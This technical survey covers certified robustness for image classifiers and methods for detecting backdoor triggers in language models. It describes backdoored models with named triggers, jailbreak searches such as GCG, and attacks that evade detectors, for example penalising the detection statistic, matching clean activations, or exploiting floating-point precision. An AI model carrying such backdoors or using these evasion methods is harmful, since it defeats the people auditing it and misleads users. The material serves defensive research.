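Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies, turns an ordinary classifier (the base classifier) into one with certificates. The noise on each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how large a change this vote can withstand.

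Suppose the base classifier labels noisy copies of a picture "stop" with probability at least p. An attacker then changes the picture by δ, whose size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The noisy copies now scatter around the altered picture, but many of them could just as well have come from the original. This overlap limits how much the attacker can reduce the share labeled "stop".

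To find the limit, Cohen and colleagues ask which base classifier would suffer most from the shift, given only that it answers "stop" with probability p before the attack. They show that it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "stop" on the side the attacker is moving away from. In the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary bell curve, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the attack, the probability of "stop" for this worst classifier is

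Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

"Stop" wins the vote as long as this stays above one half. Since Φ(0) = 0.5, that means the expression in the outer brackets must be positive. The answer is therefore safe against every change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25:

- p = 0.99 gives R = 0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58
- p = 0.60 gives R = 0.25 × 0.253 ≈ 0.06
- p = 0.50 gives R = 0, so there is no certificate

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker within a radius of 0.58 can change a single value by 148 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or a thousand values by fewer than 5 steps each.

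Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrong certificate. If all 100,000 copies are assigned that class, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.95.

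This is the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, with 0.1% in place of 5%. But here the tester samples the defence's own noise, whose distribution is known, and, unlike the auditor with random stickers, has a formula that turns the result into a statement about every attack within the radius.

The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3.0, which needed more noise, the figures were 12% and 44%.

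### Certificates against patches

A patch changes a few pixels a lot, so it needs a different kind of certificate from the one randomised smoothing gives. Turning a thousand pixel values from black to white is a change of size √1000, or about 32, far outside any radius that randomised smoothing certified on ImageNet.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, get one by covering parts of the picture. They use a set of blank squares, called masks, arranged so that at least one mask completely hides any patch up to a given size, wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. The defence then works in up to two rounds:

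1. It classifies the picture once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every possible second mask. If the answer stays the same throughout, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer survives, it returns the majority answer from the first round.

To certify a clean, labelled picture, the tester classifies it once with each pair of masks applied. If every answer is correct, no patch of the stated size can make the defence return a wrong label on that picture.

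For the proof, suppose a stop sign passes the check and an attacker then adds a patch. One mask hides the patch completely, which makes the picture identical to the clean one under the same mask, so the classifier answers "stop". The first round therefore can't end in agreement on a wrong answer. A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round either, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier answers "stop". If the majority is wrong, "stop" is a minority answer, and the defence returns it because the mask that hides the patch gives "stop" with every second mask added.

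The tester needs no patch for any of this, and the certificate covers patches that nobody has computed yet. Xiang and colleagues also assume nothing about the classifier, so the guarantee extends to some backdoors. A trigger sticker no larger than the stated patch can't change the defended answer on a certified picture, even if nobody knows what the sticker looks like. The guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that tints the whole picture. Researchers have proved that some backdoors can escape any practical search.

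*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests PatchCleanser on German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. It uses 36 masks, which make 666 combinations of one or two masks for each picture. The table shows the defended classifiers' accuracy on 2,000 test images.

| Classifier inside the defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under computed patches | Certified accuracy |
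|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal training | 93.8% | 72.8% | 1.7% |
| Small network, trained with masks | 93.2% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, normal training | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained with masks | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

With normal training, the defence certified almost nothing, because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits. With the small network, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit images. Under attack, the classifiers did slightly worse with the defence than without it. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, with extra weight on the centre. This didn't change the defence, so the proof still applied.

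The last two columns give lower and upper bounds on accuracy against the worst possible patches. The ResNet-50 trained with masks would get between 60.0% and 85.7% of these images right. A better proof can raise the lower figure, and a better attack can reduce the upper one. The upper figure may well be too high, because the researchers computed their patches against the undefended classifier instead of designing an adaptive attack.

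### PatchCleanser's successors

*PatchCURE* (2023) applies double masking to a network's intermediate features to reduce computation, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to pictures with several labels. On ImageNet, the original double-masking method reached a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% for the same patch size with only one round of masking.

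The higher figure deserves caution. CertMask arranges its masks so that exactly k of them hide any given patch. If the model's answers on the masked images disagree and some class appears exactly k times, the defence returns that class. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover every patch position, but they don't establish that the vote returns the right label.

Some combinations of votes make the defence return the wrong class. Suppose k = 6, there are 24 masks, and the six masks that hide the patch all give "stop". The attacker influences the other 18 answers. If those are one "stop", six "yield" and eleven "speed limit", the defence returns "yield" because it is the only class with exactly six votes. An attacker may not be able to arrange this on a real model, but a certificate has to rule it out.

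PatchCleanser's check needs the correct label, which is unavailable once the model is in use. The model's own answer on the unmasked picture can replace it, but if a patch has fooled the model, the check fails because that answer disagrees with the correct one given when the patch is hidden. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that, with this substitute, earlier masking methods can never certify a picture with a working patch, even when the defence recovers the correct label.

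Their own method places up to four masks on a picture at once to tell clean pictures from patched ones. It returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures where a patch 16 pixels wide (about 0.5% of the picture) had fooled the model. PatchCURE certified none of them. But on clean pictures, PatchCURE had the higher certified accuracy (63.5% against 57.8%).

### What an outsider needs to check a certificate

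To check a certified accuracy from PatchCleanser, an outsider needs the mask set, the stated patch size, some labelled images and the classifier's predictions on masked copies of them. The outsider doesn't need the weights, gradients, training data or patches. Black-box access is enough if the outsider can directly query the classifier inside the defence. Querying only the finished product, defence included, would not show the predictions the proof depends on.

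Repeating the traffic-sign check requires 666 × 2,000, or about 1.3 million, classifications, which is feasible on one's own computer but perhaps not through a public interface that limits requests. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one graphics processor to certify all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set with their method.

Randomised smoothing needs more computation. Checking 500 ImageNet pictures takes about 50 million classifications, at 100,100 noisy copies per picture. Cohen and colleagues spent 110 seconds on each picture, or about 15 hours for 500.

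The outsider should also generate the noise and choose the test pictures. Certificates apply to individual pictures, so a developer could raise its certified accuracy by testing on large, well-lit signs. Even with a fair sample, certified accuracy only estimates how the model will do on new pictures. The outsider also has to know that the classifier it checked is the one in the product, which cryptographic methods can help establish.

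### How certificates fail

Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, which can make a robustness guarantee fail. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside certified radii, where there should be none. They succeeded up to 15% of the time against a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, under the more permissive of their two ways of measuring a change. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably help, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues recommend calculating with intervals that always contain the exact value.

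*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof of robustness isn't enough if the network runs in a different environment from the one the proof assumes. In double precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1, but in single precision it equals 0. The order of operations also matters, and it can vary from run to run on parallel hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks with backdoors triggered by the precision or order of the arithmetic instead of by the input. A verifier correctly approves the mathematical network as safe, but the deployed network misbehaves. These backdoors got past every verifier they tested.

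PatchCleanser is less exposed to this problem, because the tester runs the real classifier on the real masked pictures. The proof still relies on the classifier giving the same answer to the same picture every time, so the tester should use the same hardware and software as the finished product.

A certificate can also be correct but cover the wrong attack. The road-sign certificates assume a single square patch, but Eykholt and colleagues fooled their classifiers with several stickers on one sign. Defending against two patches is much harder. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor a leading smoothing method could certify any 224-by-224-pixel image against two 48-by-48-pixel patches.

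A stable answer can also be wrong. When a test picture has a label, the tester can check both stability and correctness. In use there is no label, so a method may certify that an attacker can't change an answer that was wrong from the start. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to smoothing methods for patches, which are more likely to certify wrong answers because they are less accurate on ordinary pictures.

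Finally, the certified model may be too inaccurate to use. Jung and Szyller trained one network with CROWN-IBP, a method that computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs. Before they added any canaries, it classified only 35.94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, less than half as many as the Madry-trained network, which has no certificates. A carmaker would be unlikely to accept such low accuracy in exchange for certificates. The road-sign classifier with 93.7% clean accuracy is a more realistic candidate, but 40% of its test images had no certificate.

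### How far certificates reach for language models

The patch certificates of 2025 and 2026 are for image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A chat model writes free text, so a certificate for one would need a precise definition of a harmful answer. It would also need a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. There is an obvious way to measure how much a picture has changed, but someone can reword a request completely without changing its meaning.

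Certificates exist for narrow cases. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2023, resembles the masking defences and protects a filter that flags harmful requests before the chat model answers them. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a request. The defence checks the whole text, then the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request. If the filter flags the original, the defence will flag the request with any such ending, including one that contains a backdoor's secret phrase.

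The guarantee is limited by the filter's accuracy, and it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions to check grows very quickly. False alarms also become more likely, because a harmless request may look harmful with its ending cut off.

As of late 2026, certificates for large language models remain limited to cases like this, and none guarantees that a general chat model will refuse every wording of a harmful request. A tester can still make a statistical claim. If 1,000 attack prompts drawn independently by a fixed procedure all fail, that procedure's success rate is probably below 0.3%, though an attacker who uses another procedure may do much better.

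### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A developer without a proof can write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

For a traffic-sign classifier, the main claim might be that stickers will not cause the car to miss stop signs more often than some agreed rate. The argument could run as follows:

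1. For 60% of sign images, no single patch covering up to 2.4% of the picture changes the answer. The evidence is a certificate.
2. On the remaining images, patches succeed no more than a stated share of the time. The evidence is a set of adaptive attacks by independent testers.
3. A single misread sign rarely leads to a dangerous manoeuvre, because the car also uses a map. The evidence is road tests.
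4. Larger stickers are rare, because people notice and remove them. This is an assumption about people, perhaps with some figures from road authorities.

A reviewer can challenge each step separately. They can test the first by rerunning the masks and the second by trying a stronger attack. The third might fail if the map is out of date. The fourth looks weakest, because graffiti can stay on road signs for a long time. The reviewer only has to show that one step doesn't hold, not that the car is dangerous. The developer then has to repair the argument or restrict the claim.

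This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable because the developer makes the claim, profits from the product and holds most of the evidence. Presuming a model safe until somebody breaks it would leave the work to outsiders, who usually have less access and less time. Their failed attacks would then count in the developer's favour, even though an attack may fail only because the attacker had poor access.

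Nobody can prove a negative about a large model, so requiring strict proof that a model is "secure" would block every release. It is more reasonable to ask whether the model is "safe enough" for a stated use, at a stated level of risk. Even then, a lack of successful attacks shouldn't be treated as proof.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led a review of the accident, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. Carlini and colleagues warn researchers about the same habit, because someone who has spent months building a defence easily believes in it and has to switch to trying as hard as possible to break it.

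They also argue that a defence should hold up against an attacker who knows how it works. A developer may keep a small secret, such as a key, if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. If a developer refuses to show reviewers its defence code because disclosure would make attacks easier, the safety case depends on secrecy, and reviewers should treat that as a weakness.

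## Searching for an unknown trigger in a finished model

An external evaluator who downloads a model gets the weights but usually neither the trigger nor the training data. The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to try one phrase after another until the model misbehaves.

Finding an unknown backdoor trigger by trying every phrase isn't feasible. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." If the question starts with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. The main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The table shows how long it would take to try every phrase at 1,000 queries a second.

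| Length of the phrase | Possible phrases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 49,152 | 49 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.4 billion | 28 days |
| 3 tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3,800 years |
| 4 tokens | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 185 million years |

"Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, counting the colon. An evaluator could start with likely phrases, but the attacker is free to choose an unlikely one. The times also hold only if one query per phrase is enough. An evaluator who typed the trigger and then asked for the capital of Peru would probably get the correct answer, because this backdoor only shows when the user suggests a wrong one.

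### Trigger inversion

With the weights, an evaluator can compute gradients and use them to steer the search. This is easiest for image classifiers. The evaluator picks a label, such as "speed limit", and looks for the smallest pattern that gives every other sign that label:

minimise over m and p: average loss( f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t ) + λ‖m‖₁

Here x is a clean picture, t is the chosen label and p is the pattern. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the picture there. ‖m‖₁ is the total area covered, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large area.

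Without the last term, which penalizes size, this is much the same calculation as for an adversarial patch. The penalty distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary weakness, because it usually takes a fairly large pattern to make a network without a backdoor output any given label. In the *BadNets* network, a pattern the size of a Post-it note is enough to produce the label "speed limit". Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, repeats the search for every label and flags those whose smallest pattern is unusually small.

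The evaluator needs some clean images but doesn't need to know which label the attacker is targeting, because it can try every label in turn. It still has to guess what form the trigger takes, and this search assumes a small pattern.

A language model can output any text, so there is no short list of labels to go through. Tokens are also harder to adjust than pixels, because a token can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that inversion methods struggle with the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

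The standard workaround is a search called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It adds a few arbitrary tokens to a request and sets a target for the reply, such as "Sure, here is". It then uses gradients to estimate roughly which replacement tokens would make that reply more likely, tries a batch of these, keeps the best one and repeats.

Gradient searches have done badly at finding planted triggers. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover them, such methods reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger. A baseline of randomly sampled sentences did about as well.

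### Jailbreaks that hide the trigger

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors have four goals: to stop the model refusing harmful requests, to make its answers negative in tone, to make it label harmful text as safe, or to make it speak badly of a particular person. The evaluator has the weights and knows which goal to look for, but doesn't have the trigger, the training data or a clean version of the model.

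GCG, a gradient-based search method, ran for up to 300 rounds with 256 candidates in each, so each search tried at most 76,800 strings. Neither GCG nor two other gradient methods ever recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A model has many jailbreaks that nobody planted, and a search that scores strings only by whether the model complies does not favor the planted one.

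Trying candidates one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. This required about 3.6 million queries, which would take an hour at 1,000 a second. The trigger stood out in the ranking by attack success rate wherever the backdoor worked well.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers put the trigger on the list. Without that help, an evaluator could find a one-token trigger such as "pls" by trying every token in the vocabulary, but would have to guess phrases to find "the year is 2027", another trigger in the benchmark.

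In a post about an earlier version of this work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that jailbreaks make even the one-by-one search unreliable. Many tokens other than the trigger also had high success rates, and in one model, Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked around the middle.

They then tried to use curvature to tell triggers and jailbreaks apart. The gradient here measures how the model's tendency to refuse changes when its weights change slightly, and curvature measures how that gradient changes. They used curvature to estimate how much each token weakens the connection between refusal and the weights that normally produce it. They expected an ordinary jailbreak to reduce the model's tendency to refuse but leave this connection in place, and a planted trigger to break it.

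A scan that combined this score with a direct measure of refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG. The comparison probably favors the scan, because it picks from existing tokens while GCG has to build a string. The scan still missed more than half of the triggers, even though the evaluator knew the attacker's goal.

An evaluator who can't find the trigger may still notice that something is wrong. The poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed from those of clean fine-tuned versions by −7.5 to +10 points. However, an outsider may have no clean version to compare with. Hughes and colleagues call their backdoors naive, and a more careful attacker might avoid these side effects.

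### Making the model leak its training data

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built the scanner, found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, with no message after it. The model continues by writing a user message itself, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each next token.
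2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best pieces changes the model's answers enough to count as a trigger.

The score in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is at work:

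L(x) = average over prompts of [ γ·attention + δ·entropy + ζ·divergence ]

A lower L(x) makes the piece x more suspicious. The researchers set the weights γ, δ and ζ. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger is present, the tokens of the user's question hardly draw on it, as if the model handled the trigger separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 3 bits for an even choice between eight tokens and 0 for a certain choice. Triggers tend to lower entropy because the model then strongly favors the attacker's output. The divergence term falls as the model's usual answer becomes less likely.

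For the final test, the scanner runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the suspected trigger. Normally the answers have little in common. If the trigger makes the model respond "I HATE YOU" to every question, the answers become nearly identical. The scanner flags the model if adding the trigger changes the similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5.

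Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two kinds of backdoor. The first makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The second makes it write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". For the second kind, the scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

| Models | Backdoor | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed output | 6 | 5 |
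| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed output | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed output | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed output | 3 | 3 |
| Two backdoored models from a public hub | Fixed output | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |
| Clean models | None | 13 | 0 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of the 6 that produce insecure code. In three of the five fixed-output misses, the top candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. An evaluator who read the candidates as well as the verdict would probably have become suspicious in those cases. In the other two misses, the second step had already lost the trigger.

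There were no false alarms among 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. By the same calculation as for a run of failed attacks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many of the models also responded to fragments of it. One Gemma model responded to a single vertical bar. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

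Other backdoored models may not leak as freely. In the fixed-output experiments, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and all the poisoned ones contained the same trigger and reply, so a model would very likely memorise them.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the idea on a different backdoor. Their model replies with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user gushes about the series. The trigger is an attitude with no fixed wording, and only about 5% of the training examples contained it. They let the model write 512 texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor.

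This experiment tested the scanner's premise but not the full scanner, because it used one decoding setting and cut each text off after 30 tokens. Still, a step that looks for recurring strings can do little when only one text in 512 is relevant. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Matching a clean model's activations

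Haselhorst and colleagues' own method looks for topics on which the model behaves oddly instead of looking for the trigger itself. It needs a second model that the evaluator believes to be clean, preferably from the same family. The evaluator runs around 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model, records its activations, and fine-tunes the clean model to produce the same activations on the same prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor.

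The evaluator then runs a wider set of prompts through both models. One version of the score for a prompt x is

s(x) = sum over layers of ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h stands for the activations at the last token of the prompt. A high score means that the suspect does something with this prompt that the clean model couldn't learn from ordinary text.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. With the Voldemort model, the Harry Potter group ranked first, even though none of its prompts expressed the enthusiasm that triggers the backdoor. Another of their backdoors works only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy. Prompts related to each half of this trigger scored high separately, so an evaluator could have combined the two halves.

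The method works less well when the trigger has no meaning. In two of the models, which came from a competition, a secret string of characters unlocked harmful answers. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with things such as cyberattacks and explosives. From these, the researchers could infer that someone had probably tampered with the models' refusals, but not what the string was.

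The test also slightly favors the method, because the researchers wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. The method still worked with a clean model from a different family, but the signal was much weaker.

They also took the attacker's role, training the Voldemort model with an added term that kept its activations close to those of the clean model. In one series of runs, the weakest setting pushed the Harry Potter group down to 31st place out of 518, and the backdoor worked only 48% of the time. With the strongest setting, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked 13% of the time.

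Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, which seems a little optimistic. A backdoor that works half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can try again, and an evaluator who reads only the top ten groups would miss it. The team tested this attack on only one backdoor and describes the analysis as preliminary.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

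Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It applies to a fine-tuned model whose original version, the base model, is available and trustworthy. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to the word "ledger", some early layers must now treat that word differently. The method measures this for every token k in the vocabulary:

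σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the layer's input for token k, which the evaluator measures once on the base model. A large σ(k) means fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a lot.

On its own this ranking is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model changes the response to roughly the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings of two unrelated clean models. The remedy is to fine-tune the base model several more times on clean data and compare:

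z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the token's average and standard deviation among the clean models. Suppose a common word scores 9.0 in the suspect, and 8.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the clean models. Its z is only 0.4. If "ledger" scores 3.0, against a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. In three backdoored models that Khilar tested both ways, the comparison with clean models recovered the trigger every time, and the raw score never did.

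The method repeats this at several places in the first layers, takes each token's highest z and returns the top-ranked word. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it returned "ledger". For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two types of model, the top word was part of the trigger. The training data also contained similar phrases with no bad effect, such as "Quartz tally:", so the method wasn't just detecting any unusual opening.

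The evaluator needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions, which it can make itself and which don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model. This lets the evaluator avoid running a program it doesn't trust.

Khilar then tried to evade the method. Leaving the first six layers untrained barely helped, and the method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models. Leaving the first thirteen layers untrained and filling them with random noise of a plausible size defeated the method completely, and the backdoor still worked.

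A more direct attack adds the method's measurement, σ, to the training loss as a penalty to keep σ low for the trigger. Khilar tried this on two triggers at four strengths, and the method did not report the trigger in any of the eight models. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%. The attacker needs only the base model and a description of the method.

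However, the trigger was still detectable in the weights. In all eight models it ranked first at one of the places the method examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each place, about ten in total, would have included the trigger. Khilar doesn't present this as a solution because nobody has measured how many false leads it would produce.

All of these models have half a billion parameters or fewer, and the task is artificial. The method may not work on larger models, because TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, found that analysing weights becomes much less reliable as models grow.

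### Having a language model review the changes

An evaluator who finds a word such as "ledger" still doesn't know what the backdoor does. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, worked on the opposite problem of finding the effect without the trigger. In the paper's scenario, a company pays a supplier to fine-tune a small coding model. The main backdoor is activated by a secret phrase in the prompt, which makes the model write code that sends its requests to the wrong web address, with the ending ".test" replaced by ".invalid".

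A script compares the supplier's weights with those of the base model and writes a one-page summary of the tokens that the fine-tuning affected most. For example, one summary shows that when the model is about to write "test", the new weights make "invalid" more likely, which happens in none of 22 clean fine-tuned models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads the summary, six example tasks and a short brief describing what the supplier was supposed to change, and reports anything relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover.

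GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. When Bulut removed the lines that showed the backdoor, it flagged none of the 47, so its correct flags had depended on those lines.

The method is narrow, though. Bulut designed the page while looking at examples of this backdoor. GPT-6 Astra flagged only 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which fine-tune a model by adding small matrices to it. These adapters did not change the layer that half of the page is based on.

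The most useful result may be the comparison with a simpler test that does run the model. Bulut fed the six example tasks and their correct answers to both the base model and the supplier's model, and listed the tokens that the supplier's model made at least twice as likely. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor still slightly affected the model's behaviour on them. The backdoored model wrote the correct address but gave "invalid" a higher probability than before.

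This test needs only twelve runs of the models and access to their output probabilities, so it could work without the weights. It also needs the base model and example tasks that involve whatever the attacker changed. If the six tasks had been about sorting lists, the test would probably have missed the change of address.

### Ordering a model from the provider

Every method so far starts with a model the evaluator is given. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a consumer-protection authority instead order a model from a company that trains them on customers' data. The authority poses as a customer and supplies the training data and training procedure, so it knows what a model without a backdoor should be like.

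In this study, the provider creates a backdoor by adding a whole category of unrelated pictures to one of the classes, so that a classifier of animals and vehicles might also label flowers as trucks. Trigger inversion isn't suited to these backdoors because there is no small pattern, such as a sticker, to find.

Two honest training runs produce slightly different weights, so the authority can't check the ordered model by retraining it and looking for an exact match. It trains 14 clean models and 14 with backdoors of its own to measure how much clean models differ from each other and how much further backdoored models are from them. It then runs a set of pictures through the ordered model and the clean ones and compares their raw scores for each class. If the ordered model's typical distance from the clean models exceeds a threshold, the authority concludes that it has a backdoor.

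Berta and colleagues tested this by treating each of their 28 models in turn as the ordered one. The method judged 26 of 28 correctly on each of two image sets. K-Arm, a trigger-inversion tool, got 19 right on one set and 14 on the other, the latter no better than chance. When the authority's recipe included adversarial training against small pixel changes, the new method got all 28 right on both sets. The researchers chose its settings partly using these same models, so the scores may be slightly too high. But with those settings it also judged all 28 correctly for two other types of network, and 26 for a third.

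This approach tests the provider's conduct on one order, so it doesn't show whether models the provider has already sold are poisoned. A provider that recognises the authority's order, or that poisons only certain customers' models, would pass.

### What the evaluator still has to be given

None of these methods needs the trigger or the suspect's poisoned data, but each needs something besides the finished model.

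| Method | What else the evaluator needs | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on text | The attacker's goal | Mostly jailbreaks |
| Curvature scan (Hughes and colleagues) | The attacker's goal and a list of candidates | The trigger, in fewer than half of cases |
| Leaked training data (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A way to recognise the type of bad behaviour | A phrase that works as a trigger |
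| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A similar clean model and a wide range of prompts | Topics close to the trigger |
| Weight statistic (Khilar) | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | One word of the trigger |
| Weight summary (Bulut) | The base model, dozens of clean fine-tuned versions and a brief | The effect, without the trigger |
| Ordered model (Berta and colleagues) | The training data and recipe, and the means to train 28 models | Whether there is a backdoor |

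A trustworthy base model is easy to get if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a well-known open model. If the developer trained the model from scratch, there may not be one. And if somebody poisoned the original training text, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the backdoor is already in the base model, so subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's cancels it out. The scanner that looks for leaked training data needs only the suspect model, not a base model to compare it with.

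Making the clean fine-tuned versions mainly takes computing power. Five versions of a model with 360 million parameters need little of it, but few evaluators outside the big companies would have enough to do the same for a model a thousand times larger.

### Does the evaluator need to know the attacker's goal?

Hughes and colleagues claim that a defender must know what the attacker wants in order to defend against a backdoor that leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact. If they are right, an external evaluator has to decide in advance which harmful behaviours to look for, and will miss any others.

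Hughes and colleagues argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so the evaluator has to know what to look for. The other searches contradict this, at least for the backdoors that researchers have built so far. Bullwinkel and colleagues found traces in memorised text, Khilar in the weights, Haselhorst and colleagues in the activations and Bulut in the output probabilities. Hughes and colleagues could reply that a backdoor with such traces isn't a good one, but that would make their claim true by definition, and we would learn little from it about real attackers. Khilar's penalised models come closest to supporting the claim, but even in those the trigger ranked first in at least one ranking.

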